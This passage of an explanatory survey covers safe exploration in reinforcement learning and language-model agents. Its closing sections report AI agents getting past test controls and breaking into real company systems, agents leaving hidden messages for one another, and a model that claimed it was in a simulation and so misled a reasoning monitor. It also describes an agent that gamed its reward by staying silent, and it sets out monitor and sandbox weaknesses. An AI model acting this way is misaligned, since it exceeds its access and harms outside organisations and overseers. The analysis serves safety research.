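Kosoy's agent learns the most from a mentor who acts well only occasionally, but it is also the most exposed to a mentor's mistake. If the mentor steps into a trap even once, the agent discards every hypothesis under which the mentor would never do so, including the true one. It may then treat the trap as safe. Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, raised a similar concern about *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version in which the mentor knows both the environment and the reward. He asked how the method could avoid traps if the mentor was only more likely to choose better actions,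 since such a mentor might fall into one. Kosoy's 2019 theorem assumes that the mentor never does.

According to a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a later delegative scheme still requires people to behave well in certain ways, such as judging their chances of success accurately.

According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent can be only as safe as the mentor, apart from a small error. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 on each step has only about a one in 22,000 chance of avoiding it for 100,000 steps, so matching that mentor would not make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost certain to avoid catastrophe over the whole period, and that if none exists, it may be better not to use the system.

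## How does a learner with a neural network tell what it does not know?

Visit counts work only if states recur. A greyscale camera image of 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 brightness values, and a robot that stands in the same corridor twice will almost never record the same ones. Almost every state would therefore count as unknown, however long the robot worked. In such tasks the agent usually predicts the next state with a neural network, which outputs a prediction for every state-action pair, including pairs unlike any in its training data. The agent therefore needs a detector, a separate test of whether the prediction is reliable.

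### Distance to stored cases

One detector measures how far a new state is from past experience. PI-SRL, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from an existing controller that is safe but not very good. The agent stores cases from that controller's behaviour, each with a state, the action taken there and an estimate of later reward. A state is known if the nearest stored state is within a distance θ. In a known state, the agent takes the action from the nearest case and adds a little random noise to find better actions. In an unknown state, the original controller takes over until the agent returns to a known state.

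The fallback starts only after the agent has entered an unknown state, so it helps only if that state isn't already a disaster. PI-SRL also classifies states rather than state-action pairs. The noise makes the agent try new actions in known states, and one of these could take a helicopter from a known position into the ground. The designer controls this risk by setting the amount of noise. With no noise, the agent is as safe as the original controller but learns nothing new.

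The detector will classify an unknown state as known if θ is too large or if the distance doesn't reflect the differences that matter. PI-SRL uses straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If a helicopter's state lists position in metres and tilt in radians, a tilt of 0.5 radians (about 29°) counts the same as a shift of half a metre. The problem is worse with images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an obstacle that changes four pixels from 0 to 1 moves the image a distance of 2, while a lamp that brightens every pixel by 0.05 moves it 3.2. With θ = 2.5, the agent would treat the brighter image as unknown and the one with the obstacle as known. The paper acknowledges that straight-line distance is unsuitable for many problems and uses four tasks where it had worked before: car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management.

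### Disagreement among networks

A second detector trains several networks on the same data and compares their predictions, which should agree where there is plenty of data but may differ elsewhere. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses four networks that start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. For each state-action pair, the agent computes the largest distance between any two of the predicted next states. It treats the pair as known if this distance is at most a threshold that the designer adjusts.

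Networks with the same structure and training data can also extend a pattern in the same wrong way, and the detector will then classify the state-action pair as known. The detector compares only the average outcome that each network predicts. If an action usually moves a robot forward one metre but drops it down a shaft once in 1,000 tries, all four networks may predict one metre. And if a car's state doesn't include whether the road is wet, data from dry roads will make the networks agree about wet roads too.

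MOReL is a method for offline learning. The agent plans in a known-set MDP whose end state, HALT, gives a penalty at every step instead of zero reward. In the theorem, the penalty is −R_max, the worst reward possible in the real task, so the planner has a strong incentive to avoid leaving the known set. It can still choose to leave, because MOReL does not limit the probability of doing so.

### How soon the best policy needs unknown pairs

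Kidambi and colleagues' theorem uses a stricter detector than the four networks. A pair is known only if the agent can guarantee that its estimated transition probabilities are within a total variation distance α of the true ones. (Total variation distance is half the L1 distance.) The hitting time T is the step at which the optimal policy first takes an unknown pair, counted from zero, and is infinite if it never does. Apart from errors in planning and in the estimated starting state, the learned policy's loss compared with the optimal one is at most

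4γR_max α / (1 − γ)² + 2R_max E[γ^T] / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount per step. The second term is a discounted form of the value inequality, in which 2R_max/(1 − γ) takes the place of H and later exits count for less.

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can lose more than 200. If the optimal policy always takes an unknown pair at once, the second term is 200. If it first does so after 100 steps, the term is 73, and after 500 steps it is 1.3. Because the discount gives late exits little weight, E[γ^T] does not measure the probability of an exit. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can improve on the bound's dependence on E[γ^T] by more than a logarithmic factor.

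The first term is small only if the estimates are very accurate. At α = 0.01 it is 396, almost twice the largest possible loss. To bring it down to 10, the agent needs an α of about 0.00025 for every pair it calls known. Agreement among four networks doesn't guarantee that accuracy, so the theorem explains the design of the practical version but doesn't apply to it.

### What MOReL achieved in 2020

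Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated bodies that had to learn to hop, walk or run, with five sets of recorded data for each. MOReL had the highest average reward in 12 of the 20 combinations of body and data set. The next best method, a variant of BRAC, had the highest in five. MOReL did best in all ten combinations for Ant and Hopper, and in none of the five for HalfCheetah.

MOReL was also tested on D4RL, a benchmark that appeared at about the same time, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. It averaged 64.4 over 12 datasets, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO, two methods from the same period. Its performance depended heavily on the quality of the data. On Ant, its return was 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from an untrained one.

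These tests measured reward, not harm or the number of unknown pairs the final policy took, so the evidence that the penalty worked is indirect. Without the penalty, the same learner at first matched older methods, but on three of the four bodies its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement, apparently because it began exploiting errors in its model.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. Two of the newer methods below, which learn while acting, keep the ensemble but no longer divide transitions sharply into known and unknown. They instead follow MOPO, which subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. MOPO had the lower benchmark score, but a gradual penalty also works for costs.

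### Calibrated confidence sets

A third approach gives each prediction a margin of error. For every state-action pair, the agent predicts an outcome μ with uncertainty σ, and it treats any outcome within βσ of μ as plausible. These sets of plausible outcomes are calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, they contain the true outcomes for all pairs at once. An agent that plans for the worst case within calibrated sets is then safe in the real task with at least the same probability.

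Calibrating a model's uncertainty about state-action pairs the agent has never tried requires an assumption about how they relate to pairs it has tried. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, argue that every method needs such an assumption. Their agent stays in a closed set of pairs whose states all meet the safety constraint. This set can grow only if data from inside it reduces the uncertainty outside it, which requires the task's dynamics to be continuous in some way. The process stops when the set can't grow and data from inside it can't improve the model further, so any unknown pairs still outside the set stay outside.

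Designers usually assume that the true function has a norm of at most B in a space of smooth functions defined by a kernel, which sets how much an observation at one point affects predictions at nearby points. Under this assumption, Gaussian processes give calibrated margins. If B is too small, or the kernel assumes the function changes more gradually than it does, the margins shrink too quickly and an unknown pair counts as known, as happens with a Lipschitz constant that is too small. A designer can check calibration on recorded data, but that data does not include the pairs where calibration matters most.

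### Stopping before the agent runs out of safe actions

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) applies confidence sets to costs. Each state-action pair has an unknown safety cost between 0 and 1, which must not exceed a threshold b at any step. The paper's method, MASE, allows an action only if its estimated cost plus the margin of error is at most b. If the agent reaches a state where no action qualifies, it makes an emergency stop and returns to the start. The action that led there receives a larger penalty when the agent is more certain about the costs.

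If the margins are calibrated, MASE meets the cost limit at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. This is stricter than a limit on average cost. But the proof requires an emergency stop to be possible and safe from any state, which is true of a robot vacuum cleaner but not of a helicopter.

The practical version of MASE combines a deep Gaussian process for the costs with TRPO, a standard learning algorithm. Wachi and colleagues tested it on two tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems, in which a point robot and a car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The limit on total cost per episode was 20. Ordinary TRPO broke this limit repeatedly, as did CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, two methods that aim to meet an average cost limit. Sauté RL, which aims to meet the limit in every episode, broke it in some. MASE stayed within the limit in all five runs of each task, but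 its final reward was lower than that of the other methods.

"Never" here means that the total never exceeds 20, though the agent can still enter hazards. Each unsafe step costs 1, and the threshold b is the remaining budget. As long as at least 1 remains, no single step can exceed it, so every action is allowed however uncertain its cost. The agent could therefore take 20 unsafe steps before the detector ruled out any action. Wachi and colleagues report emergency stops in 154 of 500 episodes for the point robot and 397 of 500 for the car. Under this rule, the agent had almost exhausted its budget before each stop. In the last 100 episodes, the counts were 24 and 46, so the agent had learned to need fewer stops but still relied on them.

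### Exploring where the model is least certain

ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) keeps a confidence set for the dynamics instead of the costs. A policy qualifies as safe if its average cost per episode stays within a budget under every model in that set. In the first phase, the agent ignores the task's reward and follows the safe policy that visits the most uncertain state-action pairs. The new data narrow the confidence set, so more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward among the safe policies.

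The theorem assumes smooth dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise and at least one policy known from the start to be safe. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost stays within budget in every episode. After enough episodes of exploration, the agent also finds a policy within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The number of episodes needed grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many.

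As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes, on swinging up a pendulum and a pole attached to a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration, unlike a version that used only the central prediction and OpAx, an exploration method without safety rules. ActSafe ended with a lower reward. A single run of ten episodes without safety cost rules out only failure rates above about 26%, so the comparison with the other two methods is more informative than the absence of cost.

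Next, As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe with an ensemble of networks on Safety Gym tasks with camera images. They say that safety is impractical with randomly initialised networks and no other knowledge, so all the agents first had 200,000 steps to collect data, during which violations didn't count. After that, ActSafe broke the cost limit much less than CPO and two methods designed for images, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In three harder tasks, which gave a reward only for reaching a goal, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued reward alone, and broke the limit once.

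Both the theory and the tests rely on episodes that restart. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues remove this requirement in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*. Their agent plans optimistically towards informative states but takes only actions it considers safe under its pessimistic model. It may never reach those states, but it keeps learning on the way. They prove that the agent learns the dynamics to any chosen tolerance, subject to noise, in finite time, and that it stays safe throughout with high probability. A second algorithm learns only as much as it needs for nearly optimal reward. They demonstrate the approach on car racing and on a drone subject to aerodynamic effects.

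### Handing over to a trained policy

SOOPER, the 2026 algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a cautious prior policy, trained in a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over. SOOPER needs neither an emergency stop nor a separate exploration phase. E4 uses a similar sum to decide when to return, but SOOPER's agent computes it in both known and unknown states.

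In SOOPER, the agent improves its own policy in simulated episodes, which end wherever the prior policy would have taken over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from there. SOOPER can estimate this value because the prior policy acts next, whereas the designer of a known-set MDP has to choose, without data, a value for leaving the known set. The agent also gets a bonus for uncertain state-action pairs, so it learns about the task while pursuing reward.

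With probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected discounted cost within budget in every episode. Its total loss of reward over N episodes grows no faster than Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much the data can still reveal about the dynamics. This bound guarantees a vanishing average loss per episode only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics.

In five simulated tasks, the agents trained a prior policy under altered physics and then continued training under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. The comparison included SAILR, which also has a backup policy, and CRPO and Primal-Dual, two constrained methods without guarantees during training. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres.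 Over five runs, SOOPER's final reward was about twice the prior policy's.

Ending the simulated episodes signaled to the agent that the prior policy had taken over. Without that signal, the agent kept incurring high costs. When the prior policy was a simple rule that braked the robot, the agent stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than with a trained policy.

### From the theorems to the networks

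The theorems for ActSafe, SOOPER and the Gaussian-process version of MASE assume that costs change smoothly. All three papers run tests in Safety Gym, where the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the agent touches a hazard. The smoothness constant that the theorems require doesn't exist for such a jump, so the theorems wouldn't apply to these tests even if everything else in the practical versions were exact.

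A second gap concerns the set of plausible models, which in ActSafe's theory is a continuous band that contains the true dynamics with high probability. In the version for images, the set contains only the networks in the ensemble, almost certainly none of which matches the true dynamics exactly. The worst case among a few networks may be much milder than the real worst case.

SOOPER accounts for uncertainty by adding λσ to the forecast cost at every step. For a state of four numbers, a discount of 0.99, noise of 0.1, β = 1 and costs of at most 1, the theorem's formula gives λ = 2,970. In the practical version, λ is a setting. In the pole-on-cart task, raising λ made the agent meet the limit more consistently but reduced its reward.

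The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. A policy trained in a simulator trains mostly in the states it visits itself, but it has to take over from whatever state exploration has reached. In *SafeExplorer*, a recovery policy's success depended heavily on whether it had trained in the states where it took over.

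The theorem limits discounted cost, but the experiments report undiscounted cost. The reported costs are also averages, by default over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have gone over the limit. The race car results are the best evidence that the approach works outside a simulator, but they come from a small arena with one kind of hazard.

### Which methods limit unknown transitions?

| Method | What the guarantee limits | What happens at an uncertain pair |
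| --- | --- | --- |
| PI-SRL | no stated probability | the original controller takes over after the agent enters an unknown state |
| MOReL | loss of reward | the planner expects the worst possible reward |
| MASE | cost at each step | the agent avoids it if its cost might exceed the remaining budget |
| ActSafe | average cost per episode | the agent seeks it out if the policy is safe |
| Prajapat and colleagues | safety throughout one continuous run | the agent plans towards it and stops short if necessary |
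| SOOPER | average discounted cost per episode | the prior policy takes over if the forecast is too high |

None of these guarantees limits the chance of an unknown transition. This matters for the robot in the corridor, because its designers have no signal for the damage behind the door. If no state-action pair in the building has a recorded cost, every policy meets ActSafe's budget in theory, and ActSafe's exploration phase would send the robot through the door because its model is uncertain about the room.

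SOOPER would be more cautious, because its cost forecast adds a penalty for uncertainty even where the real cost is zero. The agent's own policy can take an action with uncertainty σ at step t only if γ^t λσ is below the budget. With λ = 2,970 and a budget of 25, this excludes any action with an uncertainty above 0.0084 at the start of an episode. Discounting raises this limit over time, and after 500 steps it is about 150 times higher. The limit does not apply to the prior policy's actions.

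A designer could instead use any of the three detectors to define the known set and apply an exit limit. The limit would be only as reliable as the detector. Suppose 1% of the pairs it labels known are actually unknown, and these errors are spread at random. A policy that takes ten pairs labeled known per episode then has about a 9.6% chance of an unknown transition, although its calculated exit probability is zero. The chance could be higher for an agent that searches for high reward, because when the networks predict the same wrong outcome for a pair, that outcome can look better than any real one.

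## Can the training of language-model agents be limited in this way?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent can also use tools by writing commands, which a program runs, returning the results as more text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) treat the agent's whole history as its state. The action is the next token or, on a coarser scale, the next command.

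With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible transcripts of 100 tokens. The same full state therefore almost never recurs, so visit counts fail as they do for camera images.

### Kinds of action and kinds of effect

The designer therefore has to group actions into kinds and count the uses of each kind. Reading a file in the project folder could become a known kind after many harmless uses, while sending data to an outside server stays unknown. But the same command can delete a test copy or a live database, so the grouping also has to consider what the action will affect.

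A single action can also be too small a unit to judge. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a model worked alone for long periods, each of its steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Cohen and colleagues define events over whole histories for a similar reason. Their example is an action that, given everything before it, will probably result in an email to the White House. A program has to predict such effects, and its predictions replace the visit count, as disagreement among networks did for camera images.

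### A penalty for departing from a trusted model

The nearest common practice avoids this grouping. A developer first trains a base model to predict text written by people, then uses reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent's behaviour departs from the base model's. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described this as standard for all leading language models. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

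KL(π‖β) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/β(x)),

where π(x) and β(x) are the probabilities that the agent and the trusted model give to a transcript x. The unit is the nat. Over a whole episode, the divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

A limit on this quantity also limits every event, including those the designer has never thought of. Let an event have probability b under the trusted model and p under the agent. Sorting all transcripts into two groups, those with the event and those without, can only reduce the divergence, so

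p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL.

The left-hand side equals p ln(1/b) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − b)) − h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The middle term is never negative, and h(p) is at most ln 2. Therefore

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/b).

Suppose the limit is 10 nats and the event has a trusted probability of e⁻²⁰, about 2 in a billion. The bound is then 10.69/20, or about 0.53. The agent can come very close to this bound by randomly choosing before each episode whether to force the event or follow the trusted model, and forcing it slightly more than half the time. The table gives the highest probabilities that the first inequality allows.

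| Probability under the trusted model | Highest probability with 1 nat | With 10 nats | Nats needed to make the event certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.36 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.10 | 0.76 | 13.8 |
| 2 in a billion | 0.06 | 0.53 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

An exit limit of κ = 0.05 would keep the probability of any unknown event in an episode at or below 0.05. To do the same for an event with a probability of 2 in a billion under the trusted model, a KL limit would have to be about 0.8 nats for the whole episode. A limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. However, a KL limit rules out events that the trusted model would never cause, while the exit limit would still allow them in up to 5% of episodes.

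A penalty is also weaker than a limit, because the agent can accept it in return for enough reward. When Cohen and colleagues tried a fixed penalty per token, it either stopped the agent from learning or was too small to matter once the agent had found a high-reward strategy.

### When the trusted model is an imitation

The base model only imitates the people whose text it learned from. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1 in a million because its data can't rule the action out. An agent allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model can then take the action with probability 0.76, even though its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

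Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable way people might behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any event that has never happened, each program that fits the data has a counterpart that behaves identically until the event and then pursues nearly the maximum reward. Both fit the data equally well, so if the switch adds n bits to the program, the counterpart keeps at least 2⁻ⁿ of the original's weight. The agent can then behave like the counterpart after the event while diverging from the imitator by at most n × ln 2 nats. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent stays safe because it can't rule out a false world model that fits all its data, whereas here the agent exploits a false model of people that the imitator can't rule out.

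More training data hardly helps. As simple events occur in the data, the program needed to describe the next unprecedented event gets longer, but its length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The size of n matters a great deal, however. If the code for the switch took 1,000 bits, the theorem would allow the switch to require up to 693 nats, so a limit of 10 nats might still prevent it. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate 693 nats after 69,300 tokens. The theorem is therefore more worrying for agents that work for days than for short conversations. Its implications for reward are worrying only if behaviour that earns nearly the maximum is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier work.

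### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. A second program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent's design guaranteed that its total divergence from the base model stayed within 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

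The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so the reward was steady while both stayed silent. The agent used most of its allowance early on to start this pattern, and continuing it took little more of the allowance. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the base model's teacher above the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of cases and above the 20-nat agent in 88.7%.

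Lengthening the conversation without raising the allowance did not make the agent behave more normally. With an allowance of 10 nats, the share of empty messages stayed about the same, and with 20 nats it rose. A per-token average would have made the longer conversations look safer, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total instead.

A 10-nat limit lets an agent always do something that the trusted model would do with a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They conclude that the agent was probably further from real people than from the model imitating them, but they did not measure this. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn enough reward. The experiment supports the claim that agents can amplify simple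 behaviour that people rarely show. However, the theorem requires behaviour that is simple because it earns the most reward, and silence was not simple for that reason. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the full theory.

### An imitator that leaves room for doubt

The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives both 0.5. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

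If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any agent within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person. With suitable settings, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of asking for help also falls towards zero.

Nobody can compute this imitator exactly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. Even an exact version would not change the numbers in the table. If the trusted person would cause an event with a probability of 2 in a billion, an agent with 10 nats could still cause it about half the time.

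### Exploration that the model chooses

In *Exploring safe exploration*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses Rohin Shah's terms to distinguish two kinds of exploration. Across-episode exploration means trying different things in different training episodes to find out what earns reward. Designers have to add an incentive for it, such as a bonus for varied behaviour, and it can lower the reward in the current episode. Within-episode exploration means gathering information that helps in the current episode, as when an agent lists the files in a folder before editing one. Ordinary training already rewards this when it leads to success.

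Hubinger argues that research on safe exploration is mainly about making across-episode exploration less harmful. A designer can often do this by changing the learning algorithm, for instance by reducing the randomness it adds. That would not stop a language-model agent from deciding, halfway through a task, to test an unfamiliar tool. An exit limit has to cover every action the policy takes, whatever the reason.

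Hubinger also worries that a model with goals of its own would explore to serve its current goals, and would have no reason to gather evidence that they are wrong. More exploration could then make the model more capable without bringing it any closer to what its designers intended.

In a comment on the post, Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, predicts that the boundaries between episodes will weaken and eventually disappear, so that the two kinds of exploration merge. Hubinger largely agrees, but expects that it will still matter whether the training process itself rewards a given piece of exploration.

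### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), tasks that seemed impossible were an important cause. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. When familiar methods failed, the agents looked for others, which is a form of within-episode exploration.

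In a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent, and training reinforced them. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left messages for one another. Calculating an exit probability for one episode requires assuming that the agent starts from a situation the designer knows, which is false if the agent can learn what was discovered in other episodes.

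Anthropic found four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which its Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. If such a model had to decide for itself whether an action was known, it could classify an attack on a real company as a familiar exercise. An outside judge can make the same mistake. In Anthropic's later tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning accepted the claim that it was in a simulation and missed the incident, although separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

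OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks for higher-risk training environments, some of which remained closed at the end of August. In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1 with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

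### A limit, a sandbox and a monitor

None of these company reports gives a numerical limit on the chance that an agent takes an untested action. They describe monitoring and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.

| Measure | What it controls | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exit limit | How often the agent tries an untested kind of action | The detector classifies an untested action as tested |
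| Sandbox | Which systems an action can affect | The sandbox has a flaw that nobody has found |
| Monitoring | How soon someone or something intervenes | The monitor misses the behaviour or reacts too late |

The numbers OpenAI gives are about monitoring. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

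Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer could limit the exit probability with a similar blocker that recognised untested kinds of action. Before each episode, a computer would decide at random whether to allow these actions, with a 0.05 probability of allowing them. Otherwise, the blocker would block the first attempt and end the task. If the blocker made no mistakes, the exit probability would be at most 0.05 whatever the agent had learned, and nobody would have to estimate transition probabilities. If it missed 1% of attempts, the exit probability could rise to about 0.06. It could rise much further if the agent learned which attempts the blocker tends to miss.

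The number of episodes would still be a problem. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. If each transcript were an episode, a limit of one in a million would allow about 481 exits, and any of them could do harm if the agent had access to real systems.
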